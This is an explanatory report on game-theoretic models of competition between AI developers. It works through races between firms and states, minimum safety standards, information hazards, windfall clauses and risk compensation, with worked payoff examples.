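# Game-Theoretic Models of Safety and Performance in AI Development, and What Minimum Safety Standards Do in Them

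## Background: how a safety-performance trade-off becomes a game

Game-theoretic models of AI development are simplified mathematical accounts of competition between firms or states that build advanced AI systems. They assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which a developer who makes a system safer gives up some capability, speed or money that would have helped it compete. Each developer chooses how much to put into safety and how much into capability or speed, and its reward depends on its rivals' choices as well as its own. Researchers use the models to work out whether competition pushes developers into more risk than they would choose together, and what happens when a government or an industry body imposes a minimum safety standard.

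*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes in general terms how competitive pressure could give AI companies a reason to underinvest in safety. Responsible development may therefore depend on solving collective action problems, in which each party follows its own interest and all of them end up worse off. A formal model specifies exactly what each company stands to win or lose. These payoffs determine whether there is a collective action problem, how severe it is, and what effect a safety standard has.

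### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Economists call a player's full plan of choices a strategy. A situation is a game when one player's result depends on what the others do. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler gave an example in *Award ceremony speech*, when he presented the 1994 Nobel prize in economics to three game theorists. A firm cuts its price to attract customers, but the cut fails if the other major firms cut theirs too.

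A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, taking the other players' choices as given. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, each a best response to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe it as a set of strategies that nobody would want to reconsider if all players announced theirs at the same moment. The unregulated equilibrium of an AI race is the Nash equilibrium when no safety standard applies.

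In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, John Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise among their choices. He did not prove that the equilibrium is unique or good for the players, and he noted that different equilibria of the same game can give players different payoffs.

### A race between two developers

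The following example is invented for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each chooses to be safe or fast without seeing the other's choice. If only one is fast, it takes the whole prize. If both make the same choice, they split it. Each fast developer adds an independent chance of a disaster, which reduces both payoffs to zero.

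In the first case, that chance is 30%. If both developers are safe, each gets 5. If only A is fast, it has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 = 7, while B gets nothing. If both are fast, they avoid disaster with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so each has an expected payoff of 0.49 × 5 = 2.45. The same calculation with a 60% chance gives the right-hand column.

| Outcome | Payoffs at 30% risk | Payoffs at 60% risk |
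|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 5 each | 5 each |
| One fast, one safe | 7 for the fast developer, 0 for the safe one | 4 for the fast developer, 0 for the safe one |
| Both fast | 2.45 each | 0.8 each |

At 30%, A does better by being fast whatever B does. A expects 7 rather than 5 if B is safe, and 2.45 rather than 0 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to be fast. Each then expects 2.45, although each would get 5 if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between individual and joint interest.

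The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood wanted to show that Nash's equilibrium could be a poor guide to behaviour. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis advisor, later added the story about two prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dresher and Flood had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and many later ones often managed to cooperate, at least partly. The equilibrium is better read as a description of the players' incentives than as a forecast of what they will do. Players can cooperate, but their cooperation is unstable because each can gain by abandoning it.

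At 60%, A now prefers to be safe if B is safe, since the whole prize at a 40% chance of survival is worth only 4. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast, since 0.8 is better than nothing. There are therefore two equilibria without randomising, one with both developers safe and one with both fast. Economists call a game like this, where each player wants to match the other, a coordination game, and this particular kind a stag hunt. A does better by choosing safety if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above 4/9, or about 44%. If both developers put the probability below that, they will race even though both would prefer not to.

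There is only weak evidence that players find the better equilibrium on their own, even in very simple settings. In *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, simulated agents learned by trial and error in a coordination game with one equilibrium that was better for both. Most pairs learned to coordinate, but they settled on the better equilibrium only slightly more often than on the worse one, and the split varied with the rewards. Simulated learners are very different from AI companies, which can talk to each other, so the result shows only that a shared preference for an outcome is not enough to bring it about.

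In the example, one game changes to the other at a risk of 50%, where a lone fast developer's expected payoff falls to 5. More dangerous technology is therefore easier to restrain if the developers agree about the danger, but they may not. If A believes the risk is 30%, B believes it is 60%, and each knows what the other believes, A will be fast whatever B does. B's best response is then to be fast too, so one developer's low estimate of the risk is enough to start the race.

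### Which game is the AI race?

Authors have modeled AI competition with several payoff structures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on scenarios built from classic games, maps capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Under this mapping, an industry can face both games at once, over different decisions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show that small changes in payoffs can turn one game into another. They start with the race to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain) as its advocates see it. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that the winner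 may not end up dominating the loser. Their revised payoffs are 3 each if neither races, 1 each if both do, and 3 for a lone racer and 0 for the other. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. Both choices give it 3 if its rival holds back, and racing gives it 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Mutual restraint would be much more secure if a lone racer clearly got less than it would under mutual restraint, as in the 60% example, where a lone fast developer expects 4 and joint safety gives 5. They warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order.

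A race can also have payoffs that create no dilemma within a single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are both unsafe in a round earn 2 each, and two who are both safe earn 1 each. Each player is tempted to play unsafe, and in a single round that is also better for the pair, a structure game theorists call Deadlock. Unsafe play can be worse for the pair only because risk builds up over the whole race. A player in an always-safe pair expects a total of 59, and a player in an always-unsafe pair expects 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping a disaster at the end. Always playing unsafe is therefore worse for the pair once the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13%.

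### When one developer moves first

So far, each developer has chosen without knowing the other's choice. Suppose instead that B sees A's choice before making its own. At 60% risk, B will match A's choice. A can predict this, so it compares its payoff of 5 if both choose safety with 0.8 if both choose speed, and chooses safety.

Solving the last decision first and reasoning backwards gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to Econlib, an online economics library. It rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats. For example, B could threaten to be fast whatever A does. If A believed this, A would be fast too, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium.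 It isn't subgame-perfect, because if A were safe, B would get 5 by being safe and only 4 by being fast.

At 30% risk, both developers still choose speed when A moves first and B second. B does better by being fast whatever A does, and A, foreseeing this, is fast too. Letting developers see each other's choices can solve a coordination problem, but it doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma.

### What a ban on the fast choice does

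If a regulator bans the fast choice for both developers and enforces the ban perfectly, each developer gets 5 in both games.

At 30% risk, the ban stops developers from making the fast choice but doesn't remove the incentive, because each would still gain 2 by breaking the rule while its rival kept it. If the perfect ban were replaced with a fine on the fast choice, charged whatever happens afterwards, the fine would have to exceed 2.45 to make safety the better choice regardless of what the rival does. A fine between 2 and 2.45 would only turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

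At 60% risk, the ban determines which equilibrium the developers reach. Once each expects the other to be safe, neither wants to break the ban, so it needs no outside enforcement. If the developers would have been safe anyway, the ban changes nothing. A standard is binding when it requires more safety than a developer would otherwise choose. In a coordination game, whether a standard is binding therefore depends on which equilibrium the developers would have reached without it.

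The difference matters most when a rule is temporary. Holt and Roth discuss American appellate judges, who competed for law clerks by hiring earlier and earlier, until they were making offers two years ahead based on first-year grades. The latest reform was a year-long moratorium on hiring, which Holt and Roth predicted would not be enough in the long term because it leaves the underlying dilemma in place. They contrast it with the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. Such clearinghouses tend to succeed when taking part is an equilibrium.

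The effect of the rule also depends on whether it covers everyone. Suppose only A must be safe, and B knows it. At 60%, B also chooses to be safe and both get 5. At 30%, B is fast and takes the prize; the chance of disaster drops from 51% to 30%, but A loses its whole expected payoff. A developer facing those payoffs could sensibly refuse to restrain itself alone and still welcome a rule that binds every developer equally. Such a rule would serve both developers as a commitment device, an arrangement that keeps players to a choice that is good for all of them but that each would otherwise abandon. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) says that agents make commitments when they "give up options in order to influence others".

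### Kinds of minimum standard

A minimum safety standard, or floor, forbids a developer from choosing a safety level below a stated value. In a model, it limits the choices open to a player. If the only choices are safe and fast, banning the fast one limits danger, cost-cutting and speed all at once. In models with a wider range of choices, these three can vary separately, so the standard can apply to different ones.

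A standard on the safety level applies directly to the outcome. In the first formal model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team picks a number between 0 and 1, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as the likelihood of avoiding disaster. A floor of 0.8 would cap the winner's risk of disaster at 20%. Such a floor is easy to define in a model, but nobody can directly measure the probability that a real AI system will cause a disaster.

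Safety spending is easier to audit, so a regulator might instead require a minimum amount of it. But spending is an input to safety, and a developer can meet the requirement and then use its safer methods to attempt a more powerful and more dangerous system. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

A rule can limit the speed of development without setting a safety level or a budget. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms choose a speed at every date, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), so a speed limit would be a ceiling below one. Slower development reduces danger only if safety research or public institutions make progress in the meantime.

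### Four questions to put to every model

1. What does a developer give up for safety? In the example a safe developer gives up the entire prize whenever its rival is fast, which is harsh. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, make safe developers pay a cost in every round and also move more slowly. Models can also let customers pay more for a safer product, which makes the sacrifice smaller.

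2. Who bears the disaster? The example has shared risk, which harms every developer, whoever caused it. Private risk harms only the developer who took it. Suppose that a failure ruins only the developer responsible and that a surviving rival then takes the prize. At 60%, a lone fast developer expects 4 and its safe rival 6, while two fast developers expect 3.2 each. Safety is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and the developers need no standard. At 30% the prisoner's dilemma survives, but racing costs each of them only 0.45 instead of 2.55. Responsibility can also fall unevenly: *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, relative to the winner's. And a payoff table for two developers leaves out the public, who may want a standard even where both developers would rather race.

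3. What does the winner gain, and how bad is it to lose? Models of AI races often express the second part as enmity, which runs from 0, when a developer is indifferent to a rival's success, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The example sits at 1, because a beaten developer and a ruined one both get nothing. If a fast winner took 7 and left 3 to its safe rival, a lone fast developer at 30% risk would expect 4.9, slightly less than the 5 from joint safety, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game with no change in the technology at all.

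4. What can players and regulators observe? Seeing a rival's choice rescued the developers at 60% risk and did nothing for them at 30%. Knowledge of a rival's capability is a separate matter, since a developer that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. A regulator has its own difficulty, because a rule binds only as far as somebody can detect a breach. Han and colleagues build this in as a probability that an unsafe developer is found out in any given round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

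## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team can choose any level of safety from none to total, whereas the two developers in the background example could only be safe or fast. The model assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to make its builder the only winner, and the paper examines what makes such a race more or less dangerous. It does not cover regulation, but a minimum safety standard is easy to add to the model.

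### The set-up

The model has n teams. Each team's capability c is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0, so all teams share a risk that only the winner's precautions affect. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

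The size of µ determines how much skipping precautions can help a team catch up with a more capable rival. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, this lets the least capable team possible tie with the most capable one possible, as long as the stronger team stays fully safe. If µ is 4, it closes only a quarter of the gap between them.

In this model, the only disadvantage of safety to a team is a lower score. If every team cut its safety by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and only the danger would increase. Although the race changes the chance of disaster, the most capable team still wins in all three equilibria below, as it would if every team were fully safe.

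### Equilibrium safety in three information cases

**No information.** If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. With probability s there is no disaster, in which case the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − e. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth es, and the expected gain from the cut is es × ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose total safety.

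Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. They also thought in 2013 that the case where teams don't know their own capability was close to the real situation, because researchers had a clear idea of their resources but did not know how hard AI would be to build.

**Private information.** Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Its safety level is a function s(x), and it wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε lets it beat some rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. Write s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores then rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′, so the cut overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as before, gives

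s′ = 1 − e(n − 1)s/x.

The solution that stays between 0 and 1 for the weakest teams is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams are safer because they can give up some performance for safety and still compete.

When the teams' capabilities are public information, the leader only has to worry about the second-placed team, whose capability is lower by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − ∆, for a payoff of about s − ∆. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to accept defeat as long as s is no higher than ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is greater than 1.

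The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the capabilities that teams might draw. With private information, the weight is the density of the winner's capability, nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. With public information, it is the density of the leader's margin, n(µ − ∆)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ. Integrating gives the following formulas.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
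|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ below en | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ below en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | ∆/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ below e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams and µ = 1, the risks are:

| What teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
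|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the public case, the second team expects to lose, so its safety level makes no difference to its payoff. When enmity is below 1, this allows other equilibria. For example, if the second team took no precautions at all, the leader could not choose a safety level above ∆ without losing the race. At enmity 0.5, the risk would then be 67% instead of 42%. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss these equilibria, but there is a good reason to set them aside. A second team that chooses a safety level below (1 − e)∆/e never does better than it would at that level, and it does worse if the leader is more cautious than expected.

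### What makes this race more dangerous

A higher µ lowers the risk in every case, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. With two teams at enmity 1, raising µ from 1 to 4 reduces the risk from 67% to 8% with private information and to 23% with public information. With no information, the risk is already zero at µ = 2. As µ approaches 0, teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, so people can at most steer research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

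Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman consider enmity the factor most open to influence, through trust between groups, shared technology, joint projects or common aims. How much halving enmity helps depends heavily on what the teams know. In the two-team example, it removes the risk entirely when teams know nothing about capabilities, but lowers it only from 67% to 56% when each team knows its own.

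More teams usually mean more danger. At µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information, and from 42% to 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. Fragmentation can also do harm by shifting a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

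However, adding teams lowers the risk of disaster when information is private and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. At µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The best-known result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both of them are. Both situations become rarer as µ grows, but close races do so more slowly, which is why public information is so much worse than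 private information at µ = 4.

Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on the other parameters. At enmity 1 and any µ up to 1, the risk is exactly the same for both, whatever the number of teams. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer. The model therefore firmly supports the claim that ignorance is safest, but gives much weaker support to the claim that laboratories should keep their progress secret from one another. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), adds the condition that the results should "persist in more realistic models and analysis" before anyone relies on them.

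### Adding a minimum safety standard

Suppose a regulator sets a floor m on every team's safety level and enforces it perfectly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not consider a floor, so the derivation below is this report's own.

With no information, each team chooses a safety level equal to the larger of the floor m and µ/(en). A floor below µ/(en) has no effect, and a higher one raises safety exactly to m.

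With public information, the floor can raise the leader's safety by limiting how far the runner-up can cut its own. To overtake a leader at safety level s, the runner-up has to go below s − ∆, but it can no longer go below m. The leader therefore can't be overtaken at any level up to ∆ + m. Without a floor it would choose ∆/e, so it now chooses the larger of ∆/e and ∆ + m, with a ceiling of 1. At enmity 1, the leader's safety rises by the full amount of the floor, even if it was already above the floor. For example, a leader with a margin ∆ of 0.4 would choose 0.4 without a floor and 0.7 with a floor of 0.3.

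Private information requires more work. Write k for e(n − 1). A team at the floor would like to cut its safety further if its capability is below mk, so every team up to that point stays at the floor. Above it, the earlier equation s′ = 1 − ks/x still holds, but the solution now has to start at s = m when x = mk. This gives

s = x/(k + 1) + (m/(k + 1))(mk/x)ᵏ.

The first term is the safety level without a floor, and the second is the extra safety that the floor produces. The extra safety shrinks as capability rises but never disappears. With two teams, enmity 1 and a floor of 0.3, a team with capability 0.6 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.375, even though 0.3 already met the floor. A weaker rival can no longer compensate by dropping its precautions below the floor, so the team has less need to drop its own.

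The next table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, with µ and enmity both equal to 1.

| Floor | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 59% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 38% | 14% |

Much of the improvement comes from teams that the rule does not directly constrain. If a floor of 0.3 only raised winners below 0.3 to that level, the risk would be 63% with private information and 59% with public information. In equilibrium, it is 59% with private information and 38% with public information.

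The floor also changes which level of information is safest. Without a floor, the race is safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities, but with a floor above about 0.17, it is safest when capabilities are public. This is because the danger under public information comes from close rivals, and the floor limits how far they can cut safety. With a floor of m, the risk is 2/3 − m + m³/3 under public information and 2/3 − m² + m³/3 under private information. A floor of 0.1 therefore lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points when capabilities are public but by only 1 point when they are private, because in the private case it mainly affects weak teams, which seldom win.

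This reversal depends on high enmity. At enmity 0.5, a floor of 0.3 reduces the risk from 56% to 45% with private information and from 42% to 34% with public information. But teams with no information were already choosing total safety without the floor, so having no information remains the safest case.

The floor leaves no team worse off in any of these cases. The most capable team still wins and has a better chance of success. The losers do at least as well as before, because they prefer the winner's success to a disaster whenever enmity is below 1. The floor therefore acts as a commitment device for the teams.

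This requires the same rule for every team. Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and a safety floor of 0.3 binds only the more capable of two teams. If that team's capability margin is 0.2, it would win without the floor by choosing a safety level of 0.2. With the floor it must choose at least 0.3, so its rival can win by choosing just under 0.1, which halves the level of safety. Safety can rise when the margin is smaller, and the average risk over all possible margins barely changes, from 67% to 66%. But the regulated team loses whenever its margin is below 0.3, which happens in 51% of races when µ = 1.

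Floors do well in this model partly because of its assumptions. It assumes that a regulator can measure safety, and it rules out risk compensation because teams do not choose how powerful to make the AI. Payoffs also do not depend on when the AI arrives, so a floor of 1, meaning total safety, is ideal for everyone. In reality, requiring total safety might mean never building the system, and the model does not account for that loss. The model gives a reason to expect a floor to help when developers cut corners only to stay ahead of each other, but it offers little guidance on how high the floor should be.

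### When the better team can lose

The highest score always wins in this race, so even the smallest advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. They keep the same capabilities, safety levels, scores and enmity, but let luck play a part. If one state's score exceeds the other's by L, it wins with probability

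1/(1 + exp(−dL)),

where d is the decisiveness of the race. At d = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if d is 5 and 73% of the time if d is 10. As d grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one, including the leader's choice of ∆/e when information is public. That is further support for setting aside the other equilibria mentioned above.

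More decisive races are generally more dangerous. If states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own, any nonzero risk always rises with decisiveness. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck, and their simulations show it falling slightly at very high decisiveness. When luck decides the race, cutting corners doesn't help a state win, so both states choose total safety and a minimum safety standard would change nothing.

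Their model also changes the result about information. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two above a decisiveness of 6. Public knowledge can be safer because luck has the most effect in close races. Two states that know they are level have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, so a little luck greatly weakens their incentive to make one. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability expects some gap between them, so the same amount of luck hardly alters its choice.

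This weakens the case for secrecy more than it weakens the original model. With the same simulation settings, the original formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues also regard complete ignorance as a limiting case, since states probably have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. Policy should then compare private with public knowledge, and which of these is safer depends on how much luck is involved. They expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development, and they warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could make states take risks they would otherwise avoid.

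Four historical cases illustrate the theory, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public information. In the missile race of the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal without demonstrating it, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The case shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. It is weak evidence for the model, which is about precautions rather than the number of missiles. One chosen case for each combination also cannot test a theory.

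In both models, each team chooses only once, so it cannot slow down later or respond to what a rival has done. Secrecy can cause a different problem when firms make choices over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If both states' safety levels contribute equally to the outcome, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. With no information, enmity 1, µ = 1 and a perfectly decisive race, their formula gives a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

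### When a disaster is worse than losing

At enmity 1 in the original model, a rival's success and a disaster are equally bad, but a state that feared extinction would consider the disaster worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, builds on the model to study superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. Two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The preprint bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to every state. The original model's maximum enmity corresponds to W = 1 and C = 0, which make a safe loss and a catastrophe both worth 0.

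Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about who will win (0.1 on the authors' scale). Their formulas then give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

The middle range is the stag hunt from the background section, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. A moratorium sets a minimum safety level of 1. In this range, it would only have to bring the states to the better equilibrium, since neither would then want to leave it. Below 1.6, it would need outside enforcement. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, which agrees with the finding that less decisive races are safer. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers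 them, just as lower enmity reduces the risk in the original model.

In the original model with public information, a leader with a large enough margin is fully safe, so the race poses no danger. Here, when the gap between the states is large, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. For example, a laggard with a 5% chance of winning if both states pause can raise it to 19% by racing alone, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9. The resulting risk of catastrophe is still less than 3%, because the laggard usually loses.

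Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but none measures C, which represents how a government weighs a catastrophe against winning. The numerical thresholds also depend on the assumptions of a 15% risk and only two options. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, might be rational in some circumstances.

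### Changing what the losers receive

A windfall clause changes the teams' payoffs, whereas a floor restricts their choices. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 as a way for AI firms to promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the original race, mostly for the case of public information.

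The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of its prize. Firms care about the causes that receive the money, though perhaps less than they care about their own profits. A number d, called donation enmity, measures the shortfall: at 0 a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. (This d has nothing to do with decisiveness.) A successful winner then gets 1 − τd, and each loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). Losers gain a stake in the donations, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks. For the purpose of choosing safety, the firms behave exactly as if their enmity had fallen from e to

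e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the two-team example with µ and enmity both at 1, if firms pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half the prize. If firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity falls to zero, they choose total safety, and each has an expected payoff of 0.6. A floor of 1 would also produce total safety in this example, but each firm's expected payoff would be 0.5. Whether firms would prefer the full pledge or the floor depends on how much they like the good causes.

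Firms have the most reason to sign a windfall clause when the race is most dangerous, because they then have the most to gain from safety. In this example, they would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as donation enmity was below 0.83. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes a milder case as typical, with µ = 2 and enmity 0.5, where donation enmity would have to be below about 0.4.

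The model suggests that a firm that discovers it is leading often wouldn't want to back out of its pledge. Suppose a leader's margin is so small that it would choose a safety level of 0.2, and donation enmity is again 0.4. A pledge of 87% of the prize is just enough to produce total safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.65. When the leader is not already fully safe, some size of pledge benefits it whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less. A leader that would have been fully safe anyway gains nothing from a pledge and loses money if it values donations less than profits.

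Firms have a reason not to sign the clause, because a firm that stays out still benefits from its rivals' greater caution. The proposed solution is for the clause to take effect only if every competitor signs, which makes it a common rule that firms adopt voluntarily. Unlike a minimum safety standard, it does not require anyone to measure safety. But someone must collect the money after the race, when the firm that owes it may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

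## The safety-performance trade-off model: why safer methods may not make AI safer

In the Armstrong race, each team picks its safety level directly, and nobody ever discovers a way to be safe that sacrifices less performance. In a working paper of August 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled what happens when somebody does. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, introduces an interactive version of the model that the group built with Trager. It starts with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a way to make many AI systems act according to human values with a fairly small loss of performance, and every company learns about it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

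The model represents a developer's options as a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. The curve slopes downwards because making a system safer reduces its performance. A developer that chooses high performance and low safety gets a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, but also runs a larger risk of disaster. Modeling Cooperation compares this to an investor's choice between risk and return.

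A safety discovery moves the curve outwards, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the company can instead raise its performance while staying as safe as it was, or raise it further and accept more danger than before. Giving up safety gains for performance in this way is called risk compensation. According to Modeling Cooperation, it offsets only part of the gain in most activities, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition makes it worse because companies take extra risks to beat their rivals, and in the model it can offset the whole gain.

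### Two firms that spend every discovery on performance

A small example shows how the gain can disappear completely. The example is this report's own and is much simpler than the model of Trager and colleagues.

Two firms each choose a performance level p. Both have the same safety knowledge, A, and a firm avoids causing a disaster with probability A/(A + p). A disaster at either firm reduces both payoffs to zero. Otherwise the firms share a prize of 1 in proportion to their performance. Firm 1's expected payoff is therefore

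A/(A + p₁) × A/(A + p₂) × p₁/(p₁ + p₂).

Raising p₁ gives firm 1 a larger share of the prize and a smaller chance of surviving to collect it. The two effects balance when

1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = 1/(A + p₁),

which simplifies to p₁² = Ap₂. The same condition for firm 2 is p₂² = Ap₁. The only positive solution is for both firms to choose p = A, so each firm's safety is A/(A + A) = 0.5.

That number doesn't depend on A. If safety knowledge doubles, both firms double their performance, and the probability that both avoid disaster stays at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each firm's expected payoff stays at 0.125. If both had kept their performance close to zero, each firm's expected payoff would have been almost 0.5, since the size of the prize is fixed and extra performance only moves it from one firm to the other.

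The level of safety depends on how decisive the race is, as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Suppose the firms share the prize in proportion to the square root of performance, so that a lead counts for less. Both firms then choose A/3, and each firm's safety is 0.75, which again does not depend on A.

### When a discovery makes things worse

In the model of Trager and colleagues, a safety discovery can even increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires both a discovery that works at every level of performance and one particular formula for who wins.

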